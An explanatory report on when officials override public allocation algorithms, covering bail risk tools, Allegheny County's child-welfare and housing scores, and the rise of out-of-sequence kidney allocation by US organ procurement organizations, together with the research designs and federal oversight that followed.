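# How officials override public allocation algorithms in practice

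## What an override is and how to tell whether it was right

An allocation algorithm is a fixed procedure that ranks or selects people for a scarce public service or an official action. Some are points formulas, like the one that ranks patients for donated kidneys in the United States. Others are lotteries, like the computer program Washington, D.C. uses to offer many of its public school places. According to My School DC's *Key Terms*, the program follows the work of the economist Al Roth and matches applicants to schools without predicting how any child will do. Still others are predictive models. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, ranks homeless people for housing by a score from 1 to 10 that a statistical model computes from county records.

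An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. The usual argument for allowing overrides is that caseworkers and doctors learn things that no formula includes. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) connects this argument to the theory of street-level bureaucracy, which holds that frontline staff use their discretion to bridge the gap between official priorities and what they think would help. The argument against is that people are inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, which is often why agencies adopted the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges, leaves open whether an override adds information the algorithm lacks or brings back the old mistakes. An override that replaces a wrong recommendation with a better decision is called a corrective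 override, and most of the difficulty lies in telling these from the rest.

An override provision is the rule that grants the power to override, and it sets out who may do so, on what grounds, and with what approval or record. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Child Welfare Manual* has a strict one for changing the response priority that the state's hotline unit gives a report. Staff must weigh all the safety factors, get a supervisor's approval within the original response time, and write down the reasoning, and only senior staff may enter the change. Allegheny County's housing provision is much looser. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) allows an override if the score seems inconsistent with what a person has told the intake staff.

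### Forms of override

Overrides take at least five forms:

- Skipping people on a ranked list: a transplant hospital gives a kidney to someone other than the patient who accepted it, because the organ would otherwise go to waste.
- Raising one person's priority: housing staff discuss a client whose low score does not fit the client's story, and move the client up.
- Rejecting a default, meaning the outcome that takes effect unless someone acts: a supervisor closes a report of child neglect that the software had set for investigation.
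- Substituting a second assessment: a housing worker who finds a computed score implausible gives the client a questionnaire and ranks the client by that result.
- Granting a place outside the process: the head of a school system admits a child to a school that other families can enter only through the lottery.

The form of an override makes little difference to the person who loses the place, but it affects whether an auditor can detect the override by comparing the list with the awards. Skipping someone leaves a visible mismatch between the two. A raised priority or a second assessment changes the list itself, so the agency can then follow the new list exactly and the comparison will show no departure.

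Staff sometimes depart from an algorithm without overriding it. Allegheny County's housing score, for example, needs at least 90 days of client history in the county's records. When the history is too short, which the county expected in about 5% of cases, staff use an alternative questionnaire that yields a comparable score. This is a fallback, because the rule requires the switch and no one has disagreed with the algorithm. Using the questionnaire is an override only when a worker has a usable algorithmic score and chooses the questionnaire anyway. Researchers can easily confuse the two because both leave a questionnaire score on file.

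A breach is a departure that no rule permits. In organ allocation, the match run is the ranked list of compatible patients for one donated organ. *Staying Compliant*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees organ allocation, defines an allocation as out of sequence when it deviates from the match run and is also inconsistent with national policy. Whether a departure is a breach can depend on who makes it. Transplant hospitals may redirect an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but an organ procurement organization, the regional body that recovers organs and offers them to hospitals, may not. Breaches have no override provision behind them, and so no prior approval, but they still belong in the study of overrides because someone has replaced the ranking with their own judgment and researchers can ask whether the result was better.

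An override also requires a recommendation to depart from. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) scores neglect reports from 1 to 20 by the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home. According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the software defaults to screening a report out, which means closing it without an investigation, when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. It defaults to screening a report in, which means investigating it, when the report meets a high-risk rule. Supervisors may reverse either default "and do so regularly". Other reports get a score but no recommendation, so a screener's decision on them cannot count as an override. Any published override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that officials depart from, therefore depends on which cases the researcher counted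 as having a recommendation.

### Why override quality is hard to measure

Suppose a supervisor closes a neglect report that the software had set for investigation. To judge whether the supervisor was right, a researcher can check whether anyone reports the family again, but not whether an investigator would have found grounds to remove the child, because no one investigated. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses bail as its example. Researchers can see whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases the defendant.

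Outcomes can be used to check an override only when the official approved someone the algorithm would have refused. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls a consulting job on small loans. When loan officers had approved an applicant the model would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. When they had refused an applicant the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

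*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 948 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). The judge departed from the recommendation 232 times. In 162 of those cases the judge was more lenient than the tool, and the defendant's later conduct shows how the leniency turned out. In the other 70 the judge demanded cash where the tool favoured a signature bond, so nobody can observe how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. The share of overrides that were correct can vary by up to 30 percentage points, depending on what one assumes about those 70 cases.

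The outcomes of similar people who were released are an unreliable substitute for the missing outcomes of people who were detained. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the decision-maker may have seen something that the records lack, which is usually the case with overrides. If a judge detained someone because of what happened in the courtroom, a released defendant with the same file is a poor comparison.

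Even when an outcome is visible, it may be the wrong one for judging an override. Allegheny County's housing model predicts four events over the next year: a psychiatric inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency-room visits, and further homelessness. The county describes these as indicators of harm, but they leave out other harms, such as domestic violence, for which the county has separate questions and dedicated beds. A worker who gives someone higher priority because of a danger outside the four events will look mistaken by the model's measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that the decision can also change the outcome. If a family gets help after an investigation and the child stays safely at home, the high score that prompted the investigation looks like a false alarm.

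Bail overrides are unusually easy to evaluate because, as Angelova and colleagues note, the law confines judges to one question, the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out that child-welfare screeners may properly consider several things, including resources, recent investigations and the content of the call, so a screener can think the score is accurate and still depart from it.

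*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on judging decisions, warns that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, since the result usually depends on events outside the decision-maker's control. One override that ends badly is therefore very weak evidence that it was wrong. A few hundred overrides begin to provide useful evidence, if the right outcomes are measured.

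The natural comparison for judging overrides is the algorithm alone, because its recommendations would have stood had nobody intervened. For judging whether the agency should have bought the algorithm, the comparison is officials alone. In Dane County, the two comparisons had different results. Showing the judge the recommendations did not change the rate of wrong decisions. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judge with the tool at predicting both missed court dates and new violent crime. A county might therefore cancel the contract or conclude that its human oversight worked, depending on which result it saw. Dane County did not achieve "complementarity" as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it, which requires the assisted human to beat both the human alone and the machine alone.

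Leniency can distort the comparison too. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm will probably see more of them miss court, however well the judge chose them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. If a judge's overrides only change how many people are released, the judge and the algorithm will then have the same results. Any remaining difference reflects how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones.

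### Ways round the missing outcomes

The simplest research design compares decisions before and after an agency introduces a tool. It requires only existing records, but it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes during the same period, such as a new director or a scandal in the press.

Accidents can make it easier to tell whether overrides were right. In Allegheny County, a software fault caused call screeners to see some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recompute the correct scores and check whether screeners departed more often from the wrong ones. Naturally paired cases also help. A deceased donor usually leaves two kidneys, so when one is allocated by the list and the other is not, comparing the two holds the donor's age and health constant.

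The strongest design of the group randomizes whether an official sees the score, and it leaves the decisions to officials. In Dane County, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this is enough to measure the difference in error rates between the two sets of hearings, even though neither error rate can be measured. Researchers can count the people who got a signature bond and behaved well, but not the people who faced cash bail and would have behaved well on a signature bond. Together, these two groups make up everyone who would behave well on a signature bond, and random assignment makes that total the same in both sets of hearings, apart from sampling error. So if the first group is larger in one set, the second must be smaller by the same amount. The argument assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's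 decision, which could be false if a judge tells a defendant about the score.

The last design uses differences between officials. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges face similar defendants, and the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would hold. Angelova and colleagues extrapolate from the outcomes of those additional releases to grade each judge. This assumes that the pattern continues among defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

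### When overrides raise accuracy

Suppose officials override a share *r* of all yes-or-no decisions and are right in a share *p* of those overrides. The right overrides correct errors and raise accuracy by *rp*, while the wrong ones introduce errors and lower it by *r*(1 − *p*). The net change in accuracy is therefore *r*(2*p* − 1).

If officials override 100 of 1,000 decisions (*r* = 10%) and 40 of those overrides are right (*p* = 40%), they fix 40 errors and create 60 new ones, so accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. Overrides leave accuracy unchanged when *p* = 50%, however accurate the algorithm is.

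The more accurate the algorithm, the harder it is for officials to be right in 50% of their overrides. If the tool is right 80% of the time, an official who overrides at random will be right only 20% of the time. The officials in the example, who are right 40% of the time, are twice as good as chance at finding the tool's mistakes, but they still introduce more errors than they correct. If the tool were right 95% of the time, they would have to be ten times as good as chance to correct as many errors as they introduce.

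The two kinds of error are plainly not equally bad in child protection, although the analysis so far treats them as if they were. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as investigating a safe family. A supervisor who overrides a screen-out, and so orders an investigation, gains nine units when right and loses one when wrong, so the break-even point drops to *p* = 10%. A supervisor who overrides a screen-in gains one unit when right and loses nine when wrong, and must be right 90% of the time to break even. With 100 overrides each and *p* = 40%, the first supervisor comes out 300 units ahead and the second 500 behind. In general, the break-even point is the loss from a wrong override divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one.

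Someone has to choose the ratio, and the two errors usually harm different people. In D'Amour's lending example, a bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant and never appears in the lender's data. In neglect screening, a needless investigation burdens the family, while a missed danger leaves the child at risk. The same override record can look poor at one ratio and excellent at another. A study that reports plain accuracy in effect uses a ratio of one, because it counts both errors equally.

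Ranked queues need a different calculation, because helping one person means passing over another. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that in 2019 more than 2,000 households went through its assessment for longer-term housing and about 800 units came free. A household that moves up displaces one that would have had the unit. The loss is just as direct with organs. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a page from the national transplant network, describes patients losing the chance to receive an organ they had been matched to.

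Pokharel and colleagues model this with two households that want the one available unit of housing. The default gives it to the worse-off household. If that household would gain 3 units of welfare and the other would gain 5, an override is worth the difference of 2, although the caseworker sees a gain of 5. The model assumes that need and benefit are unrelated, so the worse-off household would gain more only half the time. With ten households, the neediest would gain the most one time in ten. This leaves a lot of room for useful overrides, but the assumption may exaggerate it. Whether such an override is right also depends on the purpose of the service, because if the policy is to house the neediest, a caseworker who houses the person with the most to gain has changed the policy.

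If everyone higher on the list would have turned a kidney down and it would have gone to waste, giving it to someone lower down helps that patient and takes nothing from those skipped. But the official has to know what the skipped patients and their doctors would have decided, which is another unobserved outcome.

Overrides can also be limited by managers' patience or by the number of open places, and then one that would improve on the default may still be better saved for another case. In the simplest version of the model, a caseworker has one override and two periods to use it. The best rule is to use it in the first period only if the gain is at least the average gain expected in the second, counting cases with nothing to gain as zero.

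### Automation bias and its opposite

Officials can catch a wrong recommendation only if they check for one, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into omissions, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commissions, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence.

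The clearest evidence of how strong the effect can be comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictional and its error rate was high, so the figures do not transfer directly to a working tool, but experience clearly did not fully protect readers from wrong suggestions.

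The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, distrust of a sound score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts even though it still outperformed the human alternative. It also cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. This is more worrying for oversight than either tendency alone, because such monitors may override at a reasonable rate and still leave the worst errors in place.

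It is unclear whether staff in a public agency will tend towards automation bias or algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis and control, where there is a fact to find, while most research on aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. Many allocation tools make forecasts, which suggests aversion. But time pressure and complex tasks push people towards over-reliance, and staff on a busy hotline face both.

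Even an official who checks everything can rely too heavily on a score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* examines people who treat a recommendation as independent of their own information when the two share evidence. A neglect screener who reads about a parent's criminal record, and then sees a high score partly computed from it, may count the record twice. A recommendation also influences decisions beyond the information in the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases.

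An override rate alone is little evidence of whether officials' decisions were right. Officials might override 3% of recommendations because the tool is excellent or because they have stopped reading the files. They might override 30% because they are well informed or because they are stubborn. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether officials override wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

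## Kidneys offered outside the ranked list

Researchers can check overrides unusually well in US kidney allocation, because a computer logs each patient's place in line and most donors provide two kidneys. Officials bypassed the list for about 2% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2020 and for more than a fifth in 2024.

### From the donor to an accepted offer

About 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney. When a deceased donor's kidneys become available, a computer program generates a ranked list of patients for that donor, called the match run. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* that rank depends mainly on waiting time. Extra priority goes to children, patients whose immune systems would attack most donated kidneys, and patients registered at transplant hospitals near the donor.

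The order also depends on the quality of the kidney. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) estimates this on a scale from 0% to 100%, using eight facts about the donor, including age, weight, diabetes and cause of death. A kidney with a high KDPI will probably fail sooner. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) describes four KDPI bands (0–20%, 21–34%, 35–85% and 86–100%), each with its own priority rules. Patients who are expected to live longest after a transplant come first for the best kidneys.

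The organ procurement organization (OPO) then works down the list, often starting before surgeons have removed the kidney. Each offer goes to a patient's transplant hospital, which decides on the patient's behalf. The hospital can decline or enter a "provisional yes". OPTN's *Redefining Provisional Yes and the Approach to Organ Offer and Acceptance* defines this as having evaluated the offer and being interested in the organ or in more information about it. If the hospital declines, the OPO offers the kidney to the next patient. Hospitals can set filters to screen out kidneys they would never take, but many kidneys still pass the filters and are refused hundreds of times.

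Each refusal delays the transplant. A kidney has no blood supply once it leaves the donor, and chilling slows its cells' use of energy but does not stop it, so damage accumulates. Doctors call these hours cold ischemia time, or cold time. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, cite a study by Debout and colleagues in which each additional hour raised the risk of graft failure and death. They also describe a vicious circle in which hospitals refuse a kidney, its cold time grows, and the next hospital refuses it for that reason. Refusals that cite cold time rise substantially about four hours after recovery. By then, OPOs have on average offered an at-risk kidney to fewer than 17 hospitals.

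### How an OPO leaves the list

An OPO that expects trouble placing a kidney can stop following the match run and call a hospital known for accepting hard-to-place kidneys. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes one OPO that ranks hospitals by how readily they have accepted such kidneys, adjusts the ranking for geography, and updates it twice a year, when new registry data come out.

The call is often an open offer, which lets the hospital choose any of its own patients. Hospitals can also pass over their own patients when an offer arrives in the normal order, but that is a separate practice. Yu and colleagues point out that the skipped hospitals may never learn that a kidney was available for their patients, and that an OPO can make the switch at any point in the match run.

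For each patient it skips, the OPO enters a bypass code. OPTN, the national network that writes allocation policy, treats five codes as signs of out-of-sequence allocation:

- 861, an operational reason at the OPO
- 862, medical urgency involving the donor
- 863, no offer because of an attempt at expedited placement
- 887, not offered, expedited placement
- 799, "other", with a written explanation

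Yu and colleagues found roughly 15 million skipped offers in the match runs for kidneys transplanted from 2020 through 2024. About nine in ten carried code 863, and fewer than 4,000 carried the code for medical urgency. These are counts of skipped patients, not kidneys, so one decision to expedite can add thousands to the total.

### Why most of it breaks the rules

Open offers usually count as out of sequence under the official definition, because they depart from both the match run and OPTN policy. Federal regulations require OPOs to offer organs to patients, one after another in ranked order, and not to hospitals. Most out-of-sequence allocation breaches these regulations, because the exception for organs that would otherwise be wasted applies only when a hospital has received an organ and finds that the intended patient cannot use it, as HRSA (2025) repeated in a letter of 30 May.

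OPOs had some reason to think otherwise. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies them, wrote new performance rules for OPOs in 2020. When commenters objected that OPOs sometimes run out of time to place an organ, CMS cited the waste exception and replied that the constraints of the allocation system did not justify failing to place a transplantable organ. OPTN (2025) quotes this exchange to defend the practice. CMS also said that the exception belonged to hospitals, so it never gave OPOs permission to skip patients. But it made clear that an unplaced kidney would count against the OPO, and for several years nobody did much when an OPO skipped a patient.

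### From a few outliers to every OPO

King, Husain and colleagues (2022), in *Deceased donor kidneys allocated out of sequence by organ procurement organizations*, studied transplants from 2015 to 2019, when a few outliers accounted for much of the out-of-sequence allocation. DocWire News' *Frequency of Kidneys Allocated Out of Sequence* reports that an earlier version traced the increase in this practice to two organ procurement organizations and a few transplant hospitals. In that version, only 25% of the kidneys allocated out of sequence had a kidney donor profile index (KDPI) of 85% or more, the traditional threshold for a marginal kidney. Recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys had two fewer priority points than other recipients, equivalent to two years less waiting.

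Others soon joined the outliers. The second column below sums the annual figures from Yu and colleagues. The last two columns cover only donors whose first kidney went to a patient according to the ranked list and whose second did not.

| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Median list position where bypassing began | Median number of hospitals offered the kidney before that |
|---|---|---|---|
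| 2020 | 328 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 | 10 |

Out-of-sequence transplants made up 22.6% of all deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2024. In 2020, 15 organ procurement organizations (OPOs) placed a donor's second kidney out of sequence after placing the first by the list, and in 2024 all 56 did. But Liyanage and colleagues, cited by Ashlagi and Roth, found that these transplants were highly concentrated in a small number of hospitals in 2022 and 2023.

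One suspected cause is a change in where kidneys are offered first. The United States used to offer them first within the OPO's own service area. On 15 March 2021 it switched to a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital, to reduce regional differences in access. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, a study of one hospital's experience, associates the change with more offers, longer placement times for some kidneys and more complicated logistics. Transplants also increased after the change.

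The other main suspected cause is the set of CMS performance rules, which hold OPOs accountable for how many organs are transplanted. Hospitals, however, have an incentive to refuse kidneys that might fail. The American Society of Nephrology notes that most transplant programs exceed 90% one-year survival and that a small drop can affect a program's standing with OPTN, so some refuse kidneys that would have helped their patients. OPOs have also been recovering more kidneys of marginal quality, which hospitals are more likely to refuse.

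Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. The circles and the performance rules arrived within about four months of each other and applied nationwide, leaving no unaffected OPOs for comparison. He et al. date the start of the increase across all organs to 2019, before either change, which is consistent with both changes having accelerated an existing practice.

### Bypasses that the records miss

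The totals depend on which entries researchers count. Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Health Equity* summarises a study that found 342 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 and 2,927 in 2023. The 2020 figure is close to Yu and colleagues', but the 2023 figure is more than 500 below theirs. Part of the gap may come from code 799, "other". Yu and colleagues searched the written explanations for this code for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive" and found more than a million additional skipped offers. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined match runs from 2021 to 2023 for the same problem. But not every 799 entry is a bypass. For instance, an OPO that generates a new match run may use the code for patients whose hospitals had already refused the kidney.

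A worse problem emerged in late 2025, when Mid-America Transplant, a Missouri-based OPO, wrote to OPTN about open offers. When a hospital accepted a kidney for one patient and then decided to give it to a backup patient, the OPO would change the first patient's "yes" to "no" in the computer system. HRSA (2025) objected that the altered record hides the acceptance, the missing offer to the backup patient and the hospital's change of mind. To an auditor, it looks like an ordinary refusal. HRSA also found "yes" and "no" responses that had later been changed to bypasses, and "no" responses that had been changed to "yes". The final match run keeps only the latest response, so these changes don't appear in the data that most researchers use.

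### Two kidneys from one donor

Organ procurement organizations usually say they left the list because the kidney was hard to place. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at donors who gave two kidneys, one of which was placed through the list. If the list worked for one kidney, poor donor quality is a weak explanation for leaving the list with the other.

The study examined the 8,544 donors who had at least one kidney transplanted out of sequence from 2020 through 2024. In 4,313 cases, the organ procurement organization (OPO) had placed the first kidney by the list and the second outside it. A kidney counted as out of sequence if a bypass code appeared above its recipient on the match run, the ranked list of patients for that donor. For example, if one kidney went to the patient at position 30, bypassing began at position 100, and the other kidney went to the patient at position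 150, only the second kidney was out of sequence.

The median position at which OPOs began bypassing the list fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. A common definition of a hard-to-place kidney requires 100 refusals, but in three quarters of these cases in 2024, OPOs began bypassing before position 78. The median KDPI of the second kidneys hardly changed, at 54% in 2020 and 55% in 2024, so worse kidney quality, at least as measured by KDPI, doesn't explain the earlier bypassing.

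The two kidneys went to rather different people:

| | Placed by the list | Placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White recipients | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian recipients | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
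| Median cold time | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Median distance travelled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |

Recipients of the bypassed kidneys were also about three years older and more likely to be male and to have a college degree. Hispanic patients received similar shares of the kidneys in both groups.

Some of these gaps would exist even without bypassing. The list ranks people largely by waiting time, so even if the OPO had continued down it in order, the second kidney's recipient would probably have spent fewer years on dialysis than the first kidney's recipient, who is typically at position 9. A fair comparison would be between the actual second recipient and the next patient whose hospital would have accepted the kidney, but nobody knows who that was. Cold time has the same problem, since the second kidney to be accepted will normally have been in storage longer.

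List position is a less obvious explanation for the differences in insurance and race, though waiting time is related to both. These differences also don't seem to come only from sending kidneys to hospitals with different patients. In 616 cases one hospital received both kidneys, and 33.3% of the people who got the bypassed kidney were Black, about the same as among bypassed kidneys that went elsewhere. This is suggestive at best, because it leaves out who received the first kidney at those hospitals. The racial pattern also varies with the comparison. CU Anschutz, describing research by Jesse Schold, one of Yu's coauthors, reports that recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys tended to be of a race other than white, but it agrees with Yu and colleagues about private insurance and transplants before dialysis.

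Patients who received bypassed kidneys did about as well as the other group. After adjustment for age, diabetes, insurance and other characteristics, their death rate was 0.84 times that of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02). For failure of the transplanted kidney, the ratio was 0.87 (0.70 to 1.08). Neither difference is statistically significant. Fewer of the bypassed kidneys were slow to start working (34.4% against 39.0%), despite their longer cold time. A likely reason is that they went to people who had spent less time on dialysis, which the survival adjustment did not include. The results suggest that bypassing did no obvious harm to those who got the kidneys, but they don't measure its effect on the people who were skipped.

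Yu and colleagues also argue that an OPO worried about finding a willing hospital would first try the one that had just accepted the donor's other kidney. In 2024 only 14.8% of the second kidneys went to that hospital. They say that sending kidneys elsewhere added cold time and distance. Their figures support this for distance, with a median of 171 nautical miles against 99, but the cold times were almost the same (24.1 and 23.7 hours, not a significant difference). They also concede that a hospital may not want two risky kidneys from one donor.

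A donor's two kidneys can also differ. One may have a cyst or an injury from surgery, and the national data do not record such defects. Right kidneys make up 57.7% of the study's bypassed group, which may reflect differences between the two kidneys. Surgeons often prefer left kidneys because the vein is longer and easier to attach.

The study's most important gap is that it covers only transplanted kidneys. If an OPO placed the first kidney by following the list and then discarded the second, that donor does not appear. The study therefore can't show how often the second kidney is discarded when an OPO stays with the list, and without that rate, readers can't judge whether leaving the list saved the kidney. The study also covers only 38% of out-of-sequence kidneys. In the largest remaining group, OPOs allocated both kidneys out of sequence. The median KDPI of those kidneys in 2024 was 64%,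 so the case for expediting them is probably stronger.

### Does bypassing save organs?

In OPTN's 2025 reply to the government, its operations committee described out-of-sequence allocation as an attempt to reduce the number of unused organs. The committee noted that OPOs with more out-of-sequence allocation also handled more lower-quality kidneys. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a paper on matching kidneys to patients by age, argues that surgeons would rather transplant an older kidney locally and soon than wait hours while distant hospitals turn it down, by which time it may be unusable.

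The proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023 as bypassing spread, according to a study summarised by the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. HRSA and OPTN cite this parallel rise against the practice, which should have reduced discards if it saved many kidneys. But the rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because if OPOs recover more marginal kidneys, both discards and attempts to avoid them will increase. Discards might have risen further without bypassing.

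The fall in bypassing since 2024 is a better test, because more kidneys should go to waste as bypassing falls if the defence is right. He and his colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the following year. The share of kidney transplants made out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, or by 782 kidneys. If all of those had gone to waste, the share of recovered kidneys that reached a patient would have dropped by nearly 3 percentage points, other things equal, but it rose from 69.7% to 72.0%.

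Other things also changed between the two years. On October 31, 2024, OPTN removed the donor's race and hepatitis C infection from the KDPI formula, which changed the priority rules for thousands of kidneys. OPOs also recovered 1,191 fewer kidneys in the second year. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) connects the decline in donation to public concern about the transplant system. If OPOs also became choosier, the kidneys they didn't recover may have been the ones most likely to go unused. The number of transplants, which matters more to patients than the percentage of kidneys used, fell by 155, or less than 1%. The country therefore did much less bypassing and performed nearly as many transplants, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most bypasses saved kidneys that would have gone unused.

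The decline was also uneven. The out-of-sequence share stayed at about 30% in the worst KDPI band, but fell from 24.8% to 20.4% in the large middle band and from 8.0% to 5.6% in the best band. OPOs seem to have cut back where out-of-sequence offers were hardest to justify, although the new formula also moved kidneys between bands. About 97% of kidneys in the best band are transplanted anyway, so few should need an out-of-sequence offer to avoid being discarded. A minority do have hidden problems. In refusal data that Ashlagi and Roth cite from Guan and colleagues, kidneys with a KDPI below 20% behaved like much worse ones once three hospitals had each refused them for several patients at a time.

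HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* includes real national figures for December 2024 to November 2025. At the median OPO, 18.5% of kidney allocations were out of sequence, compared with 16.1% for livers, 10.7% for lungs and 4.9% for hearts. Kidneys survive longest outside the body and hearts among the shortest, so the need for speed cannot fully explain out-of-sequence allocation. The comparison is crude, because hospitals also refuse different organs at different rates.

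The design of the list itself seems to have affected how often lungs were allocated out of sequence. HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) reports that out-of-sequence lung allocations increased after 2023, when OPTN replaced fixed priority groups with a single combined score, an approach called continuous distribution. In spring 2026, OPTN changed the score to reduce the distance lungs travel. Some patients thought this change unnecessary. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote that the lung problem had "largely resolved itself" and complained that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous recommendations of OPTN's expert lung committee. The lung and liver rates do not show whether any particular organ would have gone to waste. Neither do HRSA's compliance data, which omit organs that OPOs offered but nobody accepted.

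Bypassing the list surely saves some kidneys from being discarded, particularly those that have a high KDPI and have already been refused many times. But the record does not support this justification for an OPO that places one of a donor's kidneys by the list and abandons the list for the other after offering it to ten hospitals.

### A list that changes as refusals arrive

Ashlagi and Roth accept that some kidneys need to move faster, but they would take the decision away from the organ procurement organization's staff. The match run ranks patients using what is known before the first offer, but biopsies and refusals later provide better information. When a young donor's kidney has a poor biopsy, it is still offered first to young patients waiting for excellent kidneys, and their surgeons refuse it one after another.

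The proposed alternative is an adaptive list. After each refusal, a published rule would use everything known by then to choose who gets the next offer. If a kidney began to look hard to place, it would be offered sooner to patients willing to take it. No one would be skipped, because the new order would be the official one. The OPO's judgment about when to give up on the ranked list would become part of the algorithm, where outsiders could study it.

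This is plausible because refusals help predict whether a kidney will go unused. In Guan and colleagues' data, 28% of all kidneys went unused. The share was 35% among kidneys that one hospital had refused for several patients at once before surgeons recovered them, and 88% after five such refusals. It was only 12% after a single refusal for a single patient, perhaps because surgeons consider individual patients only after deciding that the kidney is usable.

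Predicting which kidneys are at risk of going unused is easier than deciding who should get them. Sending each one to the hospital most likely to accept it would keep these kidneys concentrated in a few places, as they are now, so Ashlagi and Roth would weigh fairness as well as the chance of acceptance. One option is to offer a kidney to several hospitals at once and give it to whichever accepts for the highest-ranked patient. Britain does something similar, offering a kidney to all its transplant hospitals after a few refusals related to the organ. But the United States has more than 200 transplant hospitals, compared with Britain's 12, so it would need to send offers in batches, and many surgeons would spend time evaluating kidneys they did not get. Ashlagi and Roth also suggest giving older patients extra points for kidneys of marginal quality. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes a similar rule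 and notes that it would turn many out-of-sequence allocations into in-sequence ones. Ashlagi and Roth want regional experiments before settling on a design, because hospitals and OPOs will change their behaviour in response to the rules.

### The federal response

On 21 February 2025 the Secretary of Health and Human Services directed OPTN to fix the problem through an audit of code 799, a ban on offers made to hospitals instead of patients, a plan to enforce the waste rule and a public tool showing how often patients lose their turn. OPTN replied on 31 March with a plan under which new policies on offers, and on when bypassing might be allowed, would take 19 to 36 months.

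In a letter of 30 May, HRSA found that the plan lacked urgency and acknowledged that an OPTN committee could not keep up with its duty to review every out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA told the committee to look for patterns at each OPO and hospital instead, and to send notices to those with the most violations. Early data suggested that compliance had improved since February, which HRSA took as a sign that front-line staff responded to being told the rules.

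A public dashboard followed in August. It showed that 15.2% of allocations across all organs were out of sequence in June 2025, compared with 19% of transplants in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA also began to produce compliance reports for each of the 55 OPOs, which include how far down the list bypassing starts and which hospitals benefit. The individual reports are not public because the small numbers could identify patients. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency paused work on extending continuous distribution to more organs until OPTN had dealt with the bypassing.

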